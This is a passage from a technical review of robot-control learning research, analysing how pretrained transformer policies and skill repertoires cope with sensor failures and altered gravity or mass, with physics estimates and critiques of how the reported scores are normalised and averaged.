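|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, flickering | 76 | 519 | 511 | 637 |
| Walker, noisy | 339 | 427 | 434 | 637 |
| Quadruped, flickering | 117 | 345 | 673 | 729 |
| Quadruped, noisy | 155 | 522 | 711 | 729 |
| Cheetah, flickering | 182 | 109 | 173 | 474 |
| Cheetah, noisy | 213 | 116 | 150 | 474 |

The model without memory scored less than half as much as the oracle in five of the six cases. On the flickering Walker, it lost 88% of the score although 80% of the observations were intact. Part of the loss arises before the robot moves. The forward model has to predict where the robot will go from observations that are sometimes blank. The backward model has to identify the task from labelled observations, and a blank one gives it the same vector whether the robot was standing or lying on its back. Jeen and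 colleagues call these problems state misidentification and task misidentification.

On the Quadruped, recurrent memory nearly closed the gap to the oracle. On the task of standing under flickering, for example, it raised the score from 65 to 950, while the oracle scored 955. On the flickering Walker, four steps of history did as well as recurrent memory, which makes sense because two blank observations in a row have a probability of only 4%. Only on the Cheetah did the model without memory score highest in both conditions. Its lead over the recurrent version on the flickering Cheetah was small compared with the variation between the five training runs. On the noisy Cheetah, its lead of 63 points slightly exceeded the standard deviation of either model, so memory may have done some harm there. On the flickering Walker, a transformer did worse than the recurrent network, and training collapsed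 when both the forward and backward models used transformers.

These experiments don't show what happens when a sensor fails without warning, because the models were pretrained on many examples of the same kind of noise or blanks used in the tests. A blank is also easy to recognise, since the 24 numbers in a real Walker observation would practically never all be exactly zero, so it serves in effect as a mask token. A single zero among the Hopper's 11 readings is much harder to recognise.

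Sensor-dropout training applies the same idea to individual sensors. Brandt and colleagues compare it with two other methods of protection, all on the same kind of transformer. For each training example, their dropout method keeps a random set of sensors and replaces the other readings with those sensors' averages. Adversarial training adds small perturbations designed to cause the largest errors. Fault-simulating pretraining goes further than C-BERT. It corrupts stretches of the recordings with averages, offsets or noise and trains the network to reconstruct the originals, then freezes the network and trains only a small output layer. They also include XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, without special protection as a reference.

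| Model | Error with working sensors (best model = 1) | Sensor filled with its average | Stuck sensor | Noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.33 | ×1.72 | ×2.53 | ×1.84 |
| Sensor dropout | 1.69 | ×1.03 | ×1.73 | ×1.89 |
| Adversarial training | 1.76 | ×1.28 | ×1.51 | ×1.35 |
| Fault-simulating pretraining | 1.60 | ×1.21 | ×1.46 | ×1.53 |
| XGBoost | 1.45 | ×1.36 | ×1.63 | ×1.26 |

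Sensor dropout almost eliminated the damage when the missing reading was replaced with the same fill value used in training. It helped less with stuck sensors and not at all with noise. Averaged over all ten kinds of fault, the model trained with dropout had a higher absolute error than the ordinary transformer, because its error was already higher without faults. Dropout therefore looks like a good choice only if the system can detect a failed sensor and replace its reading.

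The method's worse performance when all sensors work may be due to how rarely it trains with all or nearly all of them. It is equally likely to keep any possible set of sensors, so it removes about half of them on average. With 11 sensors, only 1 training example in 2,047 is complete, and only about 1 in 186 lacks exactly one sensor. A version that usually removed one or two sensors might keep most of the benefit while reducing this loss in performance, though Brandt and colleagues don't test one.

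The fault-simulating method provides the best evidence here that pretraining can produce a representation that still works when sensors are faulty, because the network stays frozen after pretraining. It did better than the other two protected transformers on stuck sensors, although pretraining had not included that fault in exactly that form. But the gain varies across datasets. When estimating heart rate from a wrist-worn device with all sensors working, the model had an error of 15.5 beats per minute, compared with 6.9 for the ordinary transformer.

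## What happens when gravity, mass or friction changes

When gravity changes, the Hopper's readings stay accurate, but it moves differently. Suppose the Hopper is in the air and its centre of mass is rising at 1 metre per second. After one time step of 0.008 seconds, it is rising at 0.92 metres per second in normal gravity, but only 0.22 in tenfold gravity.

An ordinary decision process has one transition rule, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of the next state s′ after action a in state s. A hidden-parameter decision process has a family of rules, P(s′ | s, a, c), with one rule for each value of c. The parameter c is one or more numbers, such as the strength of gravity, the limb masses and the floor friction. It stays constant during an episode and doesn't appear in the observation. The reward and the available actions are the same for every c, but the best action usually depends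 on c. The ideal policy would therefore use both s and c, while a real policy has only s and perhaps recent states and actions.

Changing the physics can produce sensor readings that are accurate but unfamiliar to the policy. In weak gravity, a Hopper may rise several metres above the ground, and its sensor will measure heights that never occurred in the recordings. The policy then has to act in a situation for which it has no examples.

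### What the same motors can do

To hold a tilted limb still, a motor needs a torque of m g l sin θ, where m is the limb's mass, l is the distance from the joint to the limb's centre of mass, and θ is the limb's angle from the vertical. For a 4-kilogram limb with l = 0.25 metres and a tilt of 30 degrees, this is 4.9 newton-metres in normal gravity and 49 in tenfold gravity. The Hopper's torque commands can't exceed 1, so in tenfold gravity it can't hold any posture that takes more than a tenth of the maximum torque in normal gravity. In fourfold gravity, the threshold is a quarter.

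Gravity also changes the timing of movements. A body that leaves the ground at speed v stays in the air for 2v/g seconds and rises v²/2g metres. A body balanced on one foot tips over faster in stronger gravity. If its mass sits at height h above the foot, a small uncorrected tilt θ₀ grows to θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h)) after t seconds. The table applies these formulas to the four multipliers that Boige and colleagues use, with a take-off speed of 2 metres per second and h = 1 metre. The last column shows how long a tilt of 1 degree takes to reach 11 degrees, roughly where a standard Hopper episode ends.

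| Gravity multiplier | Holding torque (normal = 1) | Time in the air | Height gained | Time to tip over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.1 s | 2.04 m | 3.1 s |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.6 s | 0.82 m | 2.0 s |
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 s | 0.20 m | 1.0 s |
| 4 | 4 | 0.10 s | 0.05 m | 0.5 s |
| 10 | 10 | 0.04 s | 0.02 m | 0.3 s |

When gravity is ten times stronger, a hop lasts about five time steps instead of 51. A policy that learned in normal gravity to swing its leg forward in mid-air will land with the leg still behind it.

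The actual differences are larger, because the same push produces a different take-off speed when gravity changes. Suppose that in normal gravity the leg pushes with twice the body's weight and the Hopper takes off at 2 metres per second. In a tenth of normal gravity, less of that force goes into supporting the body, so the Hopper takes off at about 2.8 metres per second and stays up for 5.6 seconds. That is most of an eight-second episode, so one badly aimed hop can decide the score. In fourfold gravity, the same push is half the body's weight, and the foot never leaves the ground.

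Gravity also affects grip. The ground can push a foot sideways with a force of at most μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction and N is the force pressing the foot down. In a tenth of normal gravity, a standing robot presses down with a tenth of its usual force, so a tenth of the usual sideways force is enough to make its foot slip. Changing μ alone has no effect until the policy's movements require more sideways force than the floor can provide.

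Doubling every mass doubles the holding torque, as doubling gravity does, but the body falls no faster than before. Inertia also doubles, so a given torque accelerates the limbs half as much. If joint damping (a joint's resistance to movement) doubles too, every term in the equations of motion doubles except the motor torque. The robot then moves exactly as if its masses and damping were normal and its motors had half their strength. This assumes that each limb's rotational inertia doubles with its mass and that the joints contain no springs.

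### Telling an impossible task from a bad policy

Weak gravity shouldn't make running impossible. Ignoring damping, any gait that works in normal gravity has a counterpart in gravity multiplied by k, in which the body follows the same path √k times as fast and uses k times the torque. For k = 0.1, the body moves at 32% of its normal speed and uses a tenth of the torque, which the motors can easily provide. A Hopper that normally runs at 2 metres per second would move at 0.63 metres per second and collect about 1,630 points over a full episode instead of 3,000, though another gait might do better.

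For k = 10, the counterpart needs ten times the torque, which the motors almost certainly can't produce. The robot may be able to move some other way, such as shuffling with a nearly straight leg, but it might not even be able to stay upright.

A low score in altered gravity can therefore mean that the policy is bad or that the task has become harder. To distinguish these, researchers can train an oracle policy under the altered physics for comparison. If the oracle collects 1,630 points in a tenth of normal gravity, a tested policy that collects 800 has reached about half of what is known to be attainable, although this is only 27% of the normal 3,000. If the oracle can't stand up in tenfold gravity, the other policies' failures there aren't evidence about pretraining, and including that setting in the average narrows the differences between the methods' scores. Boige and colleagues, whose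 policies averaged between 0.11 and 0.18 of an expert's return in altered gravity, report no such oracle.

### Tolerating new physics and inferring it

A policy can cope with a change in physics without detecting it. Suppose a controller applies a torque equal to K times the gap between a joint's target and actual angles. The limb sags until this torque balances the pull of gravity, which leaves a gap of m g l sin θ / K. For the 4-kilogram limb and K = 100 newton-metres per radian, the gap is about 3 degrees in normal gravity. In tenfold gravity it would be about 28 degrees, ignoring the change in θ as the limb sags. The controller follows the same rule in both cases, and whether the resulting error is acceptable depends on the task.

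A controller can remove the sag by adding up the gap over time and increasing the torque until the gap is gone. The total then settles at the torque needed to counter gravity. This running total is a very simple form of memory, and it works at any gravity the motors can handle, provided the limb has time to settle.

Meo and Lanillos (2021), in *Multimodal VAE Active Inference Controller*, use a similar mechanism in a simulated Panda, an industrial robot arm with seven joints. Their controller estimates the joint angles and steers that estimate towards the target. It changes the torque at a rate that depends on the mismatch between the estimated and measured angles and velocities, so the torque keeps rising while the arm lags behind. The controller forms the estimate from joint sensors and a camera, using a neural network trained on 500,000 images of the arm in random poses.

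One experiment raised gravity to that of Jupiter, 24.79 m/s², or about 2.5 times normal, without changing the controllers. The arm then reached for five targets in turn. With the manufacturer's built-in controller, it oscillated around the targets and settled slightly away from them. The controller with the camera was the least affected, and it responded faster than a version that used only joint sensors. Another experiment reduced the stiffness of the motors from 0.61 to 0.01 newton-metres per radian. The built-in controller oscillated again, while the other two overshot only a little. In normal conditions, however, the built-in controller was the fastest and most accurate of the three over 1,000 random targets.

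Meo and Lanillos attribute the arm's success to its camera, since gravity doesn't affect images. What the network learned probably matters too. It learned how the arm looks at given joint angles, which is a matter of geometry and doesn't change with gravity. The PASTA transformer learned how robots move in normal gravity, and some of that knowledge is false in any other. But the arm experiment is small, with one sequence of five targets, and an arm fixed to a base has a much easier task than the Hopper. The arm can sag and then recover as the torque builds up, while the Hopper's episode ends if it sags below 0.7 metres.

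Inferring c means estimating the physics from the effects of recent actions and adjusting the torques accordingly. The information needed for this is often available. For example, while the Hopper is in the air, its vertical velocity falls by 0.63 metres per second over eight time steps in normal gravity and by 0.063 in a tenth of normal gravity. Both changes should be much larger than the rounding error in PASTA's tokens.

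Other parameters are harder to detect. Heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate, so the policy can't infer mass from free fall and has to observe how far a known torque turns a joint. It can't detect a change in friction until a foot slips. It also can't distinguish doubled mass and damping from half-strength motors, but it doesn't need to, because the same torque commands are best in both cases.

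The PASTA transformer has a window of recent states and actions, but it doesn't need to estimate gravity from them during pretraining. While a robot is in the air, its vertical velocity always falls by the same 0.078 metres per second from one state to the next, so the network can store that number in its weights. Pretraining on four robots doesn't change this, even though each body responds differently to torques, because a token at the start of the sequence identifies the robot. The window may still be useful for other purposes, since the recordings come from 10 agents per robot and recent actions could reveal which agent's style to continue.

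The argument applies to any architecture, even one that computes an estimate ĉ of gravity and passes it to a policy f(s, ĉ). If every training example has gravity c = 1, the training error depends only on what f does near ĉ = 1. Two networks could behave identically there and completely differently at ĉ = 0.1, and training would not favour either of them. Their behaviour in weak gravity would depend on the architecture, the initial weights and whatever else training left undetermined, so they could perform well, but only by luck.

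### Choosing among stored skills

Boige and colleagues cite *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues, 2022) as the model for their gravity test, but the robots in that earlier study could adapt because each had a collection of trained policies, called skills, instead of a single policy. A robot with many ways of running may already have one that suits the new conditions. If a leg fails, for example, hopping on the other leg becomes the best available gait, even though it was too slow to be worth using before.

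They compared eight methods. Four are quality-diversity methods, which keep a collection of good policies that differ from each other. The best known, MAP-Elites, divides the possible gaits into 1,024 cells according to how much of the time each foot touches the ground. It randomly mutates stored policies, tests the new versions, and keeps one if its cell is empty or if it performs better than the policy already there. PGA-MAP-Elites also improves policies with gradient-based updates from reinforcement learning. The other four methods use reinforcement learning to train five skills at a time, with a bonus for skills that are easy to tell apart by the states they visit or the movements they produce.

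Chalumeau and colleagues trained each method for two hours on one graphics processor, using Ant, HalfCheetah and a two-legged walker in normal gravity. They then set gravity to each of 20 values, ran each skill 100 times at every value, and reported the score of the skill with the best median. At a quarter of normal gravity, PGA-MAP-Elites lost at most 40% of its score, while the reinforcement learning methods lost at least 60%. In a second test, they multiplied the motor strength of one leg by factors from 0 to 4.5. Across both tests, a quality-diversity method scored highest in 10 of the 12 most extreme scenarios. When gravity or motor strength changed by less than 50%, PGA-MAP-Elites was about as good as the reinforcement learning methods, and plain MAP-Elites was worse.

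We can't use these losses to predict how much a single policy would lose. If π₁ to πₙ are the stored skills, the collection's score is the largest of J(π₁, c), …, J(πₙ, c), which is at least as high as the score of any one skill chosen in advance. Finding the best skill also requires trying the skills in the new conditions, which takes 1,024 × 100 = 102,400 episodes at each gravity value for a full repertoire. A PASTA policy gets no trials in the new conditions and has no alternatives to choose from, so its loss should be larger even if its training was just as good.

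The quality-diversity methods may also do better partly because they have more skills to choose from. The best of 1,024 candidates will tend to beat the best of five even if the average candidate is no better. Chalumeau and colleagues did save intermediate versions of the reinforcement learning policies in a repertoire of the same size, but they describe this as a way to measure diversity, and it isn't clear whether the gravity test could use it.

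A slow gait that barely depends on gravity can keep most of its score when gravity changes, and so look very robust, but still be the worse choice. In Ant, MAP-Elites lost at most 20% of its score over the whole range of gravity values, while most methods lost at least 70% in the most extreme conditions. But the best MAP-Elites score in normal gravity was 425, compared with 1,710 for the best reinforcement learning method. Keeping 80% of 425 gives 340 points, while keeping 30% of 1,710 gives 513.

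Weak gravity and stronger motors sometimes raised the scores. In those cases, at least one stored skill worked better under the new conditions, so the policy retained more than 100% of its original score. This is another reason to compare policies with an oracle trained at the same gravity.

The strongest gravity in this study is uncertain. The paper's appendix gives a range from 2.45 to 490 m/s², which would be 0.25 to 50 times normal. At 50 times normal gravity, a hop at 2 metres per second would last 0.008 seconds, and it is hard to believe that any Ant could keep 80% of its score. The main text also describes values near normal gravity, so the upper limit may be a misprint for 49, or five times normal. Boige and colleagues tested gravity as low as a tenth of normal, below the range of the earlier study. All four of their settings change gravity by a factor of at least four, so their test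 can't show whether pretraining helps with a change of 20% or 50%.

A repertoire helps only if it already contains a suitable skill. In *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?*, Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) found that MAP-Elites did well in mazes where the obvious route is a dead end, but was at a disadvantage in a slightly modified task that required it to build on earlier skills. They didn't test altered gravity, but the result suggests that diversity is not a general solution.

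### Training with more than one version of the physics

Whether a policy can learn to infer the physics depends on which values of c it is trained on. The policy has to interpolate if the test value lies within the range of the training values, and extrapolate if it lies outside. With training values of 0.5 and 1.5, a test at 1.0 requires interpolation and a test at 2.0 requires extrapolation, although the policy was trained on neither. PASTA trains with only one value of gravity, so every altered gravity requires extrapolation.

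Jeen and colleagues tested behaviour foundation models under changed physics, adapting a test from *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer and colleagues, 2018). They collected recordings from three simulated robots with masses and joint damping set to 0.5 or 1.5 times normal, then tested the models at 1.0 and 2.0 times normal. The observations didn't indicate which version of the robot the model was controlling. They compared the same three kinds of model as in their sensor experiments. The oracle has no memory but was trained on recordings made under the test physics. The scores are averages over four tasks.

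| Robot and mass/damping in the test | No memory | Last four steps | Recurrent memory | Oracle policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1.0 | 637 | 603 | 635 | 637 |
| Quadruped, 1.0 | 551 | 394 | 767 | 729 |
| Cheetah, 1.0 | 476 | 156 | 453 | 474 |
| Walker, 2.0 | 316 | 463 | 478 | 555 |
| Quadruped, 2.0 | 333 | 263 | 704 | slightly below 704 |
| Cheetah, 2.0 | 369 | 178 | 586 | 516 |

Memory was often unnecessary for interpolation. The model without memory matched the oracle on Walker and Cheetah. It appears to tolerate the changes, since a single way of moving that works reasonably well for light and heavy bodies seems to work for normal ones too. On the Quadruped, the model without memory scored about a quarter below the oracle, and recurrent memory closed the gap.

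Memory mattered much more for extrapolation. With Quadruped's mass doubled, the model with recurrent memory scored more than twice as much as the one without. It also kept 92% of its normal-mass score, while the model without memory kept 60%. On Walker, the model with memory kept 75% and the one without kept 50%.

Policies given four steps of history scored lower than those given none in five of the six cases. Four steps should be enough to estimate roughly how strongly the body responds to a torque, so the difficulty may be in learning to use them. Giving a policy its recent history doesn't guarantee that it will adapt, even when the training data contain different versions of the physics.

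The memory model's lead over the oracle on the doubled Cheetah and Quadruped is surprising, because the oracle trained under the exact test conditions. Jeen and colleagues suspect that the oracle's training data explains the result. An exploration algorithm collected the data by steering the robot toward new situations, and it had difficulty reaching as many of them with a heavy, stiffly damped body. The oracle may therefore have learned from a poorer set of examples than the memory model, whose data came from lighter bodies that moved more freely. On Cheetah, the 70-point lead is also small compared with the variation in the memory model's scores between training runs, which have a standard deviation of 144.

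This explanation doesn't cover the Quadruped at normal mass, where the memory model also beat the oracle, by 767 to 729. Memory may help there for reasons unrelated to the physics, or the recordings from two versions of the robot may have been more useful than those from one. The score of this kind of oracle is achievable, but it isn't an upper limit. If the oracle fails, the task may be impossible, or the oracle may have had poor data or too little training.

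The scores don't prove that the memory model infers mass and damping, because it also has more parameters than the model without memory, and its memory could help in other ways. Researchers could test this more directly by taking the memory built up while the model controls a light robot and inserting it while the model controls a heavy one. If the model adapts through its memory, it should briefly use torques that are too weak. Researchers could also train a small network to read c from the memory, but success would show only that the memory contains this information, not that the policy uses it.

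Chalumeau and colleagues raise an old objection to varied training. They argue that designers can't foresee every variation, and that training on many of them makes the problem harder and may reduce performance in normal conditions. The Quadruped result for the model without memory supports the second point. That model trained on two abnormal bodies and scored a quarter lower than the oracle on the normal one. But the recurrent model had the same training data and showed no such loss on the Quadruped, and neither model clearly lost performance on Walker or Cheetah. The loss seems to arise mainly when a policy has to use one compromise for bodies that it can't tell apart.

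Doubling mass and damping is a fairly mild extrapolation. It is roughly equivalent to halving the strength of the motors. The models trained with effective motor strengths of 2 and 0.67, and the harder test used 0.5, which is a quarter weaker than the weakest setting in training. These results don't suggest that memory would let a policy trained in normal gravity work at ten times normal gravity.

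The recordings also have to show the differences. Jeen and colleagues used highly exploratory data and expect their method to struggle with recordings of a robot that moves in only a few ways, if those movements don't reveal the dynamics. Recordings of skilled robots, like PASTA's, could have this problem even if they covered several strengths of gravity. An expert trained separately at each strength would run smoothly at all of them, so the recordings would contain few examples of a policy that starts with the wrong torques and corrects them based on the result, which a robot needs to do when it first encounters a new strength of gravity.

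## What the PASTA scores show and how much is due to pretraining

Boige and colleagues divide each policy's return by an expert's, so a score of 1 means the policy collects as much reward as the expert did, presumably with working sensors and in normal gravity. The table gives the scores of four kinds of policy, averaged over the robots and all the alterations in each test.

| Policy | Sensor failure | Altered gravity |
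|---|---|---|
| Transformer pretrained on four robots | 0.69 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.01 |
| Transformer pretrained on one robot | 0.66 ± 0.01 | 0.18 ± 0.01 |
| Same transformer without pretraining | 0.55 ± 0.01 | 0.16 ± 0.01 |
| Plain network on raw readings | 0.41 ± 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.01 |

When a sensor fails, the transformer pretrained on four robots scores 0.28 higher than the plain network. The transformer without pretraining scores 0.14 higher, so pretraining adds the other 0.14. In altered gravity, the total gain is 0.06, of which 0.05 appears without pretraining. The remaining 0.01 is no larger than the reported errors, and before rounding it could have been anywhere from 0 to 0.02.

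### What the two halves of the gain contain

The half of the sensor gain that appears without pretraining isn't due to architecture alone, because the transformer is also much larger than the plain network and apparently sees more of the past. Giving the plain network the last nine observations would be an easy way to find out how much of the 0.14 comes from history.

The half that pretraining adds includes the benefit of more data. The pretrained transformer has learned from up to 40 million recorded time steps before policy training begins, while the untrained one starts with the held-out recordings. Since the pretraining recordings include the experts' actions, researchers could also train the untrained transformer to imitate those actions directly. If it then matched the pretrained one, the advantage would come from the extra recordings, not masked prediction.

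Boige and colleagues don't specify whether policy training updates the untrained transformer's random weights, though it probably does. If those weights stayed frozen while policy training updated the pretrained ones, the 0.14 would also include the benefit of that later training.

The split also depends on the order of the steps, which here is replacing the plain network with a transformer and then adding pretraining. Pretraining could instead come first, and it might help a plain network more or less than it helps a transformer. The study doesn't include a pretrained plain network, so the scores can't show whether the effect of one change depends on the other.

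Still, the pattern fits the pretraining task, which is more like coping with a dead sensor than with a change in gravity. But pretraining could also raise the sensor score just by making the policy better at running. The scores for each robot help to assess this possibility.

### One robot or four

The gravity results don't support a benefit from pretraining on several robots. The model pretrained on four robots scored 0.17 and the models pretrained on one scored 0.18, each with an error of 0.01. Boige and colleagues write that the results "reaffirm the resilience of multi-domain learning in adapting to dynamics change", but that is true only in comparison with the plain network, and most of the advantage over that network appears without any pretraining.

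For sensor failure, the evidence for pretraining on four robots is better but still modest. The model for four robots scored 0.69, against 0.66 for the specialised models. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the model for four robots did slightly better despite spending only part of its training on each robot. It also replaces four separate networks with one. Across all tasks, the specialised models were only "slightly outperformed" according to the preprint, which is more cautious wording than in the list of findings.

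### Scores for each robot

The overall scores don't show the very large differences between the robots. The next table compares the plain network with the best pretrained model that uses a separate token for each reading. The score in normal conditions comes from the imitation task, in which the policy runs with all its sensors and normal gravity. The retained share is the score under an alteration divided by the score in normal conditions.

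| Robot | Policy | Normal | Sensor failure | Retained | Altered gravity | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Plain | 1.132 | 0.896 | 79% | 0.251 | 22% |
| HalfCheetah | Pretrained | 1.154 | 1.048 | 91% | 0.369 | 32% |
| Hopper | Plain | 0.898 | 0.307 | 34% | 0.169 | 19% |
| Hopper | Pretrained | 1.078 | 0.584 | 54% | 0.290 | 27% |
| Walker2d | Plain | 0.736 | 0.339 | 46% | 0.000 | 0% |
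| Walker2d | Pretrained | 1.178 | 0.511 | 43% | 0.005 | 0.4% |
| Ant | Plain | 0.876 | 0.082 | 9% | 0.015 | 2% |
| Ant | Pretrained | 1.209 | 0.717 | 59% | 0.068 | 6% |

HalfCheetah copes best with both alterations, probably because the standard version of its task doesn't end when the robot falls. A bad torque slows it somewhat, but the same mistake could make the Hopper fall, which would end the episode early.

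Ant accounts for about half of the pretrained models' total advantage under sensor failure (0.635 of 1.236, summed over the robots). The plain network's score of 0.082 on Ant is an average over 11 failures, so the 11 scores add up to about 0.9, roughly its score in normal conditions. If none of them was negative, at most one failure could have left its score nearly unchanged. This is surprising, because zeroing three of the four orientation readings should change little as long as Ant is upright and facing forward. Either the plain network was extremely sensitive on Ant, or some failures produced negative returns, which can happen when the penalty for torque exceeds the other rewards.

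It's also surprising that the largest advantage is on Ant. None of Ant's 11 failures removes a velocity, so the advantage can't come from the most obvious use of a transformer's memory, which is estimating a lost velocity from two successive positions. Separate tokens for each reading can't explain most of it either, because the best pretrained model with one token per state scored 0.615 on Ant, compared with 0.717 with separate tokens and 0.082 for the plain network. Pretraining or model size might be responsible, but the published tables don't give the untrained transformer's scores for each robot.

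In altered gravity, most of the pretrained models' advantage comes from HalfCheetah and Hopper, at about 0.12 each. Hopper's scores have errors of 0.035 and 0.038, several times larger than HalfCheetah's, so half of this evidence is fairly noisy. Walker2d contributes almost nothing. The pretrained model averaged 0.005 on it over four strengths of gravity, so if no score was negative, it scored at most 0.02 at any of them.

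### Better running and better robustness

On Walker2d, the pretrained model scores 0.511 when a sensor fails, compared with 0.339 for the plain network, but it keeps slightly less of its normal score (43% against 46%). It scores higher with a broken sensor because it already scored 60% higher with working ones.

The pretrained models also retain a larger share of their normal score on the other robots. On Hopper, the pretrained model scores 1.9 times as high as the plain network under sensor failure. This factor is the product of a normal score 1.2 times as high and a retained share 1.58 times as high, so most of the advantage comes from the larger retained share. On Ant, the normal score is 1.4 times as high and the retained share is more than six times as high.

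These shares are approximate because Boige and colleagues report the best pretrained model separately for each task. The model that scored 0.511 on Walker2d with a broken sensor may not be the one that scored 1.178 in normal conditions. If it isn't, its normal score was lower than 1.178 and it retained more than 43%. With a normal score of 1.11, it would have retained the same share as the plain network. The plain network's shares are approximate for a similar reason, since the researchers tuned it separately for each task.

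The overall scores suggest that some of the best results come from different models. For the plain network, averaging the four robots' scores gives exactly the overall scores of 0.41 for sensor failure and 0.11 for gravity. Averaging the best pretrained model's score on each robot gives 0.715 and 0.183. These are higher than the overall scores of the model pretrained on four robots, 0.69 and 0.17, so that model evidently wasn't the best on every robot.

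*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021), a study of how researchers compare learning methods, warns that a score reported as a maximum isn't comparable with one that isn't. This affects the comparison between kinds of token in PASTA. The best model with one token per state averages 0.65 under sensor failure, and the best with one token per reading averages 0.715, but the first is apparently the best of two models and the second the best of four. If all six were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of σ, the best of four would still beat the best of two by about 0.47σ on average.

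Retained shares would be most useful for the untrained transformer, because they could show whether pretraining makes a policy more robust or just better in general, but the tables don't give its score in normal conditions. The best pretrained models average 1.155 in normal conditions, so a sensor score of 0.69 is about 60% of that. The untrained transformer's sensor score of 0.55 would also be about 60% if it scored 0.92 in normal conditions. The plain network averages 0.91. If the untrained transformer imitates experts about as well, pretraining may have improved running in general without increasing the share retained after a sensor failure. If it scores 1.1 in normal conditions, it retains only 50%, and pretraining made a real difference to robustness.

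The distinction may not matter much to a robot's owner, since a policy that scores 0.69 with a broken sensor is more useful than one that scores 0.55. But it does matter for the claim that pretraining produces robust representations. A better training method or more demonstrations could also raise the normal score, perhaps with fewer resources.

### What a score of zero or one means

Researchers commonly normalise a return J either by dividing it by the expert's return E or by calculating (J − F)/(E − F), where F is the return of a weak policy, such as one that acts at random. The second formula, which Agarwal and colleagues describe, gives a score of zero to a policy that does only as well as the weak one. Boige and colleagues don't specify which formula they use.

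A policy can score higher than the expert under either formula. All four of the best pretrained models score above 1 in normal conditions, and on Ant the score is 1.21. The expert figure may be an average over 10 agents of varying quality, which a policy that learned from all of them could exceed. A score of 0.69 therefore doesn't mean that the policy achieves 69% of what is possible. Changing E would rescale every policy's score on a given robot by the same factor. The policies' ranking and retained shares on that robot would stay the same, but the robot's weight in the overall average would change.

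A score of zero is harder to interpret because a robot can earn points without doing anything useful. Brax's Walker2d, like the standard Hopper, gets a bonus for every step it stays upright.

The plain network's score of 0.000 on Walker2d is hard to explain if Boige and colleagues simply divided its return by the expert's. Suppose the expert collects 5,000 points and the bonus is 1 point per step. A score that rounds to 0.000 would then mean a return of less than 2.5 points. But even in tenfold gravity, a torso in free fall takes about 11 steps of 0.008 seconds to drop from 1.2 metres to 0.8, the height at which a Walker2d episode ends, so the robot would collect about 11 points in bonuses. Perhaps the researchers subtracted a floor score, or the robot moved backwards fast enough to cancel the bonus.

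The rules for ending an episode may also explain part of Walker2d's failure in weak gravity. In Brax, the episode ends if the robot's torso rises above 2 metres or sinks below 0.8. Starting from 1.2 metres, the torso needs a takeoff speed of almost 4 metres per second to reach the upper limit in normal gravity, but only 1.25 in a tenth of normal gravity. An ordinary push off the ground could therefore end the episode while the robot is still upright. The standard Hopper has no upper limit on height, which may be one reason it scores so much better than Walker2d.

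### A floor and a ceiling for each strength of gravity

A do-nothing policy provides a useful floor, but researchers would have to measure it separately at each strength of gravity because staying upright is easier in weak gravity. A Hopper that merely holds its posture and starts with a tilt of 1 degree would last about 390 steps in a tenth of normal gravity and 250 in a quarter, but only about 60 in fourfold gravity and 40 in tenfold, based on the tipping times calculated earlier for a body 1 metre high. If it earned 1 point per step and an expert collected 3,000 points, its scores would be 0.13, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.01, averaging 0.06.

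The plain network scored 0.169 on the Hopper in altered gravity, and staying upright without running could account for about 0.06 of that, or over a third. Subtracting 0.06 from both scores leaves about 0.11 for the plain network and 0.23 for the best pretrained model, so the pretrained model scores about twice as much instead of 1.7 times as much. The 0.06 is only illustrative, since an actual Hopper with its motors off would fold at the joints and fall sooner than this estimate assumes. Measuring the real value would take a few hundred episodes per setting.

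An oracle policy trained at each strength of gravity would provide the matching ceiling. If O is the oracle's return and F is the do-nothing return at the same gravity, the score becomes (J − F)/(O − F). In the earlier example, a Hopper collects 800 points in a tenth of normal gravity, about half of the oracle's 1,630. Subtracting the do-nothing return of 390 from both lowers the score to (800 − 390)/(1,630 − 390), or 0.33, which means the policy achieves about a third of the oracle's improvement over doing nothing.

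If the oracle does no better than the floor, which may well happen in tenfold gravity, the denominator is close to zero and the score has no useful meaning. Researchers could leave that setting out. Walker2d should still be able to run in weak gravity, so its scores there would probably stay in and look just as bad.

### What the averages leave out

Boige and colleagues don't report separate scores for the four gravity settings. An overall gravity score of 0.17 could come from a policy that scores 0.17 in every setting, or 0.34 in both weak settings and zero in both strong ones, or 0.68 in a quarter of normal gravity and zero elsewhere. The first policy is poor everywhere, while the last would be quite useful where gravity is a quarter of normal.

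If every policy scores zero in fourfold and tenfold gravity, the averages in weak gravity are twice the reported ones. The model pretrained on four robots would then score 0.34, the untrained transformer 0.32 and the plain network 0.22. The transformer's advantage over the plain network would look larger, but pretraining would still add only 0.02, and the errors would double too. The average could also hide opposite effects, for example if pretraining helped in weak gravity and hurt in strong gravity.

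Boige and colleagues chart the interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend. It is the average of the scores from all training runs after dropping the lowest and highest quarters, so a single lucky or unlucky run has little influence. The best pretrained models' sensor scores on the four robots are 0.511, 0.584, 0.717 and 1.048. Their interquartile mean is 0.65, the average of the middle two, while their ordinary mean is 0.715.

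The interquartile mean is a sensible way to compare learning methods, but it suits a robustness test less well. With four robots and five runs each, there are 20 scores, and the five lowest could easily be the five runs of one robot. In the sensor test, the mean might discard Walker2d and HalfCheetah and describe only Ant and Hopper. If the researchers sorted the scores for each failed sensor separately, the mean would instead discard the most harmful failures, the ones a robot's operator most needs to know about.

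A performance profile keeps this information by showing the fraction of runs that score above each threshold. Suppose one policy scores 0.69 whichever sensor fails, while another scores 1.0 for seven sensors and 0.15 for the other four. Both average 0.69 to two decimal places. All of the first policy's runs score above 0.5 but none score above 0.9, while 64% of the second policy's runs score above both thresholds. Boige and colleagues publish such profiles to compare ways of training across all their tasks. Full fine-tuning has the largest fraction of runs near expert level, followed by fine-tuning of the last layer, the plain network and probing. They don't provide separate profiles for the two robustness tests.

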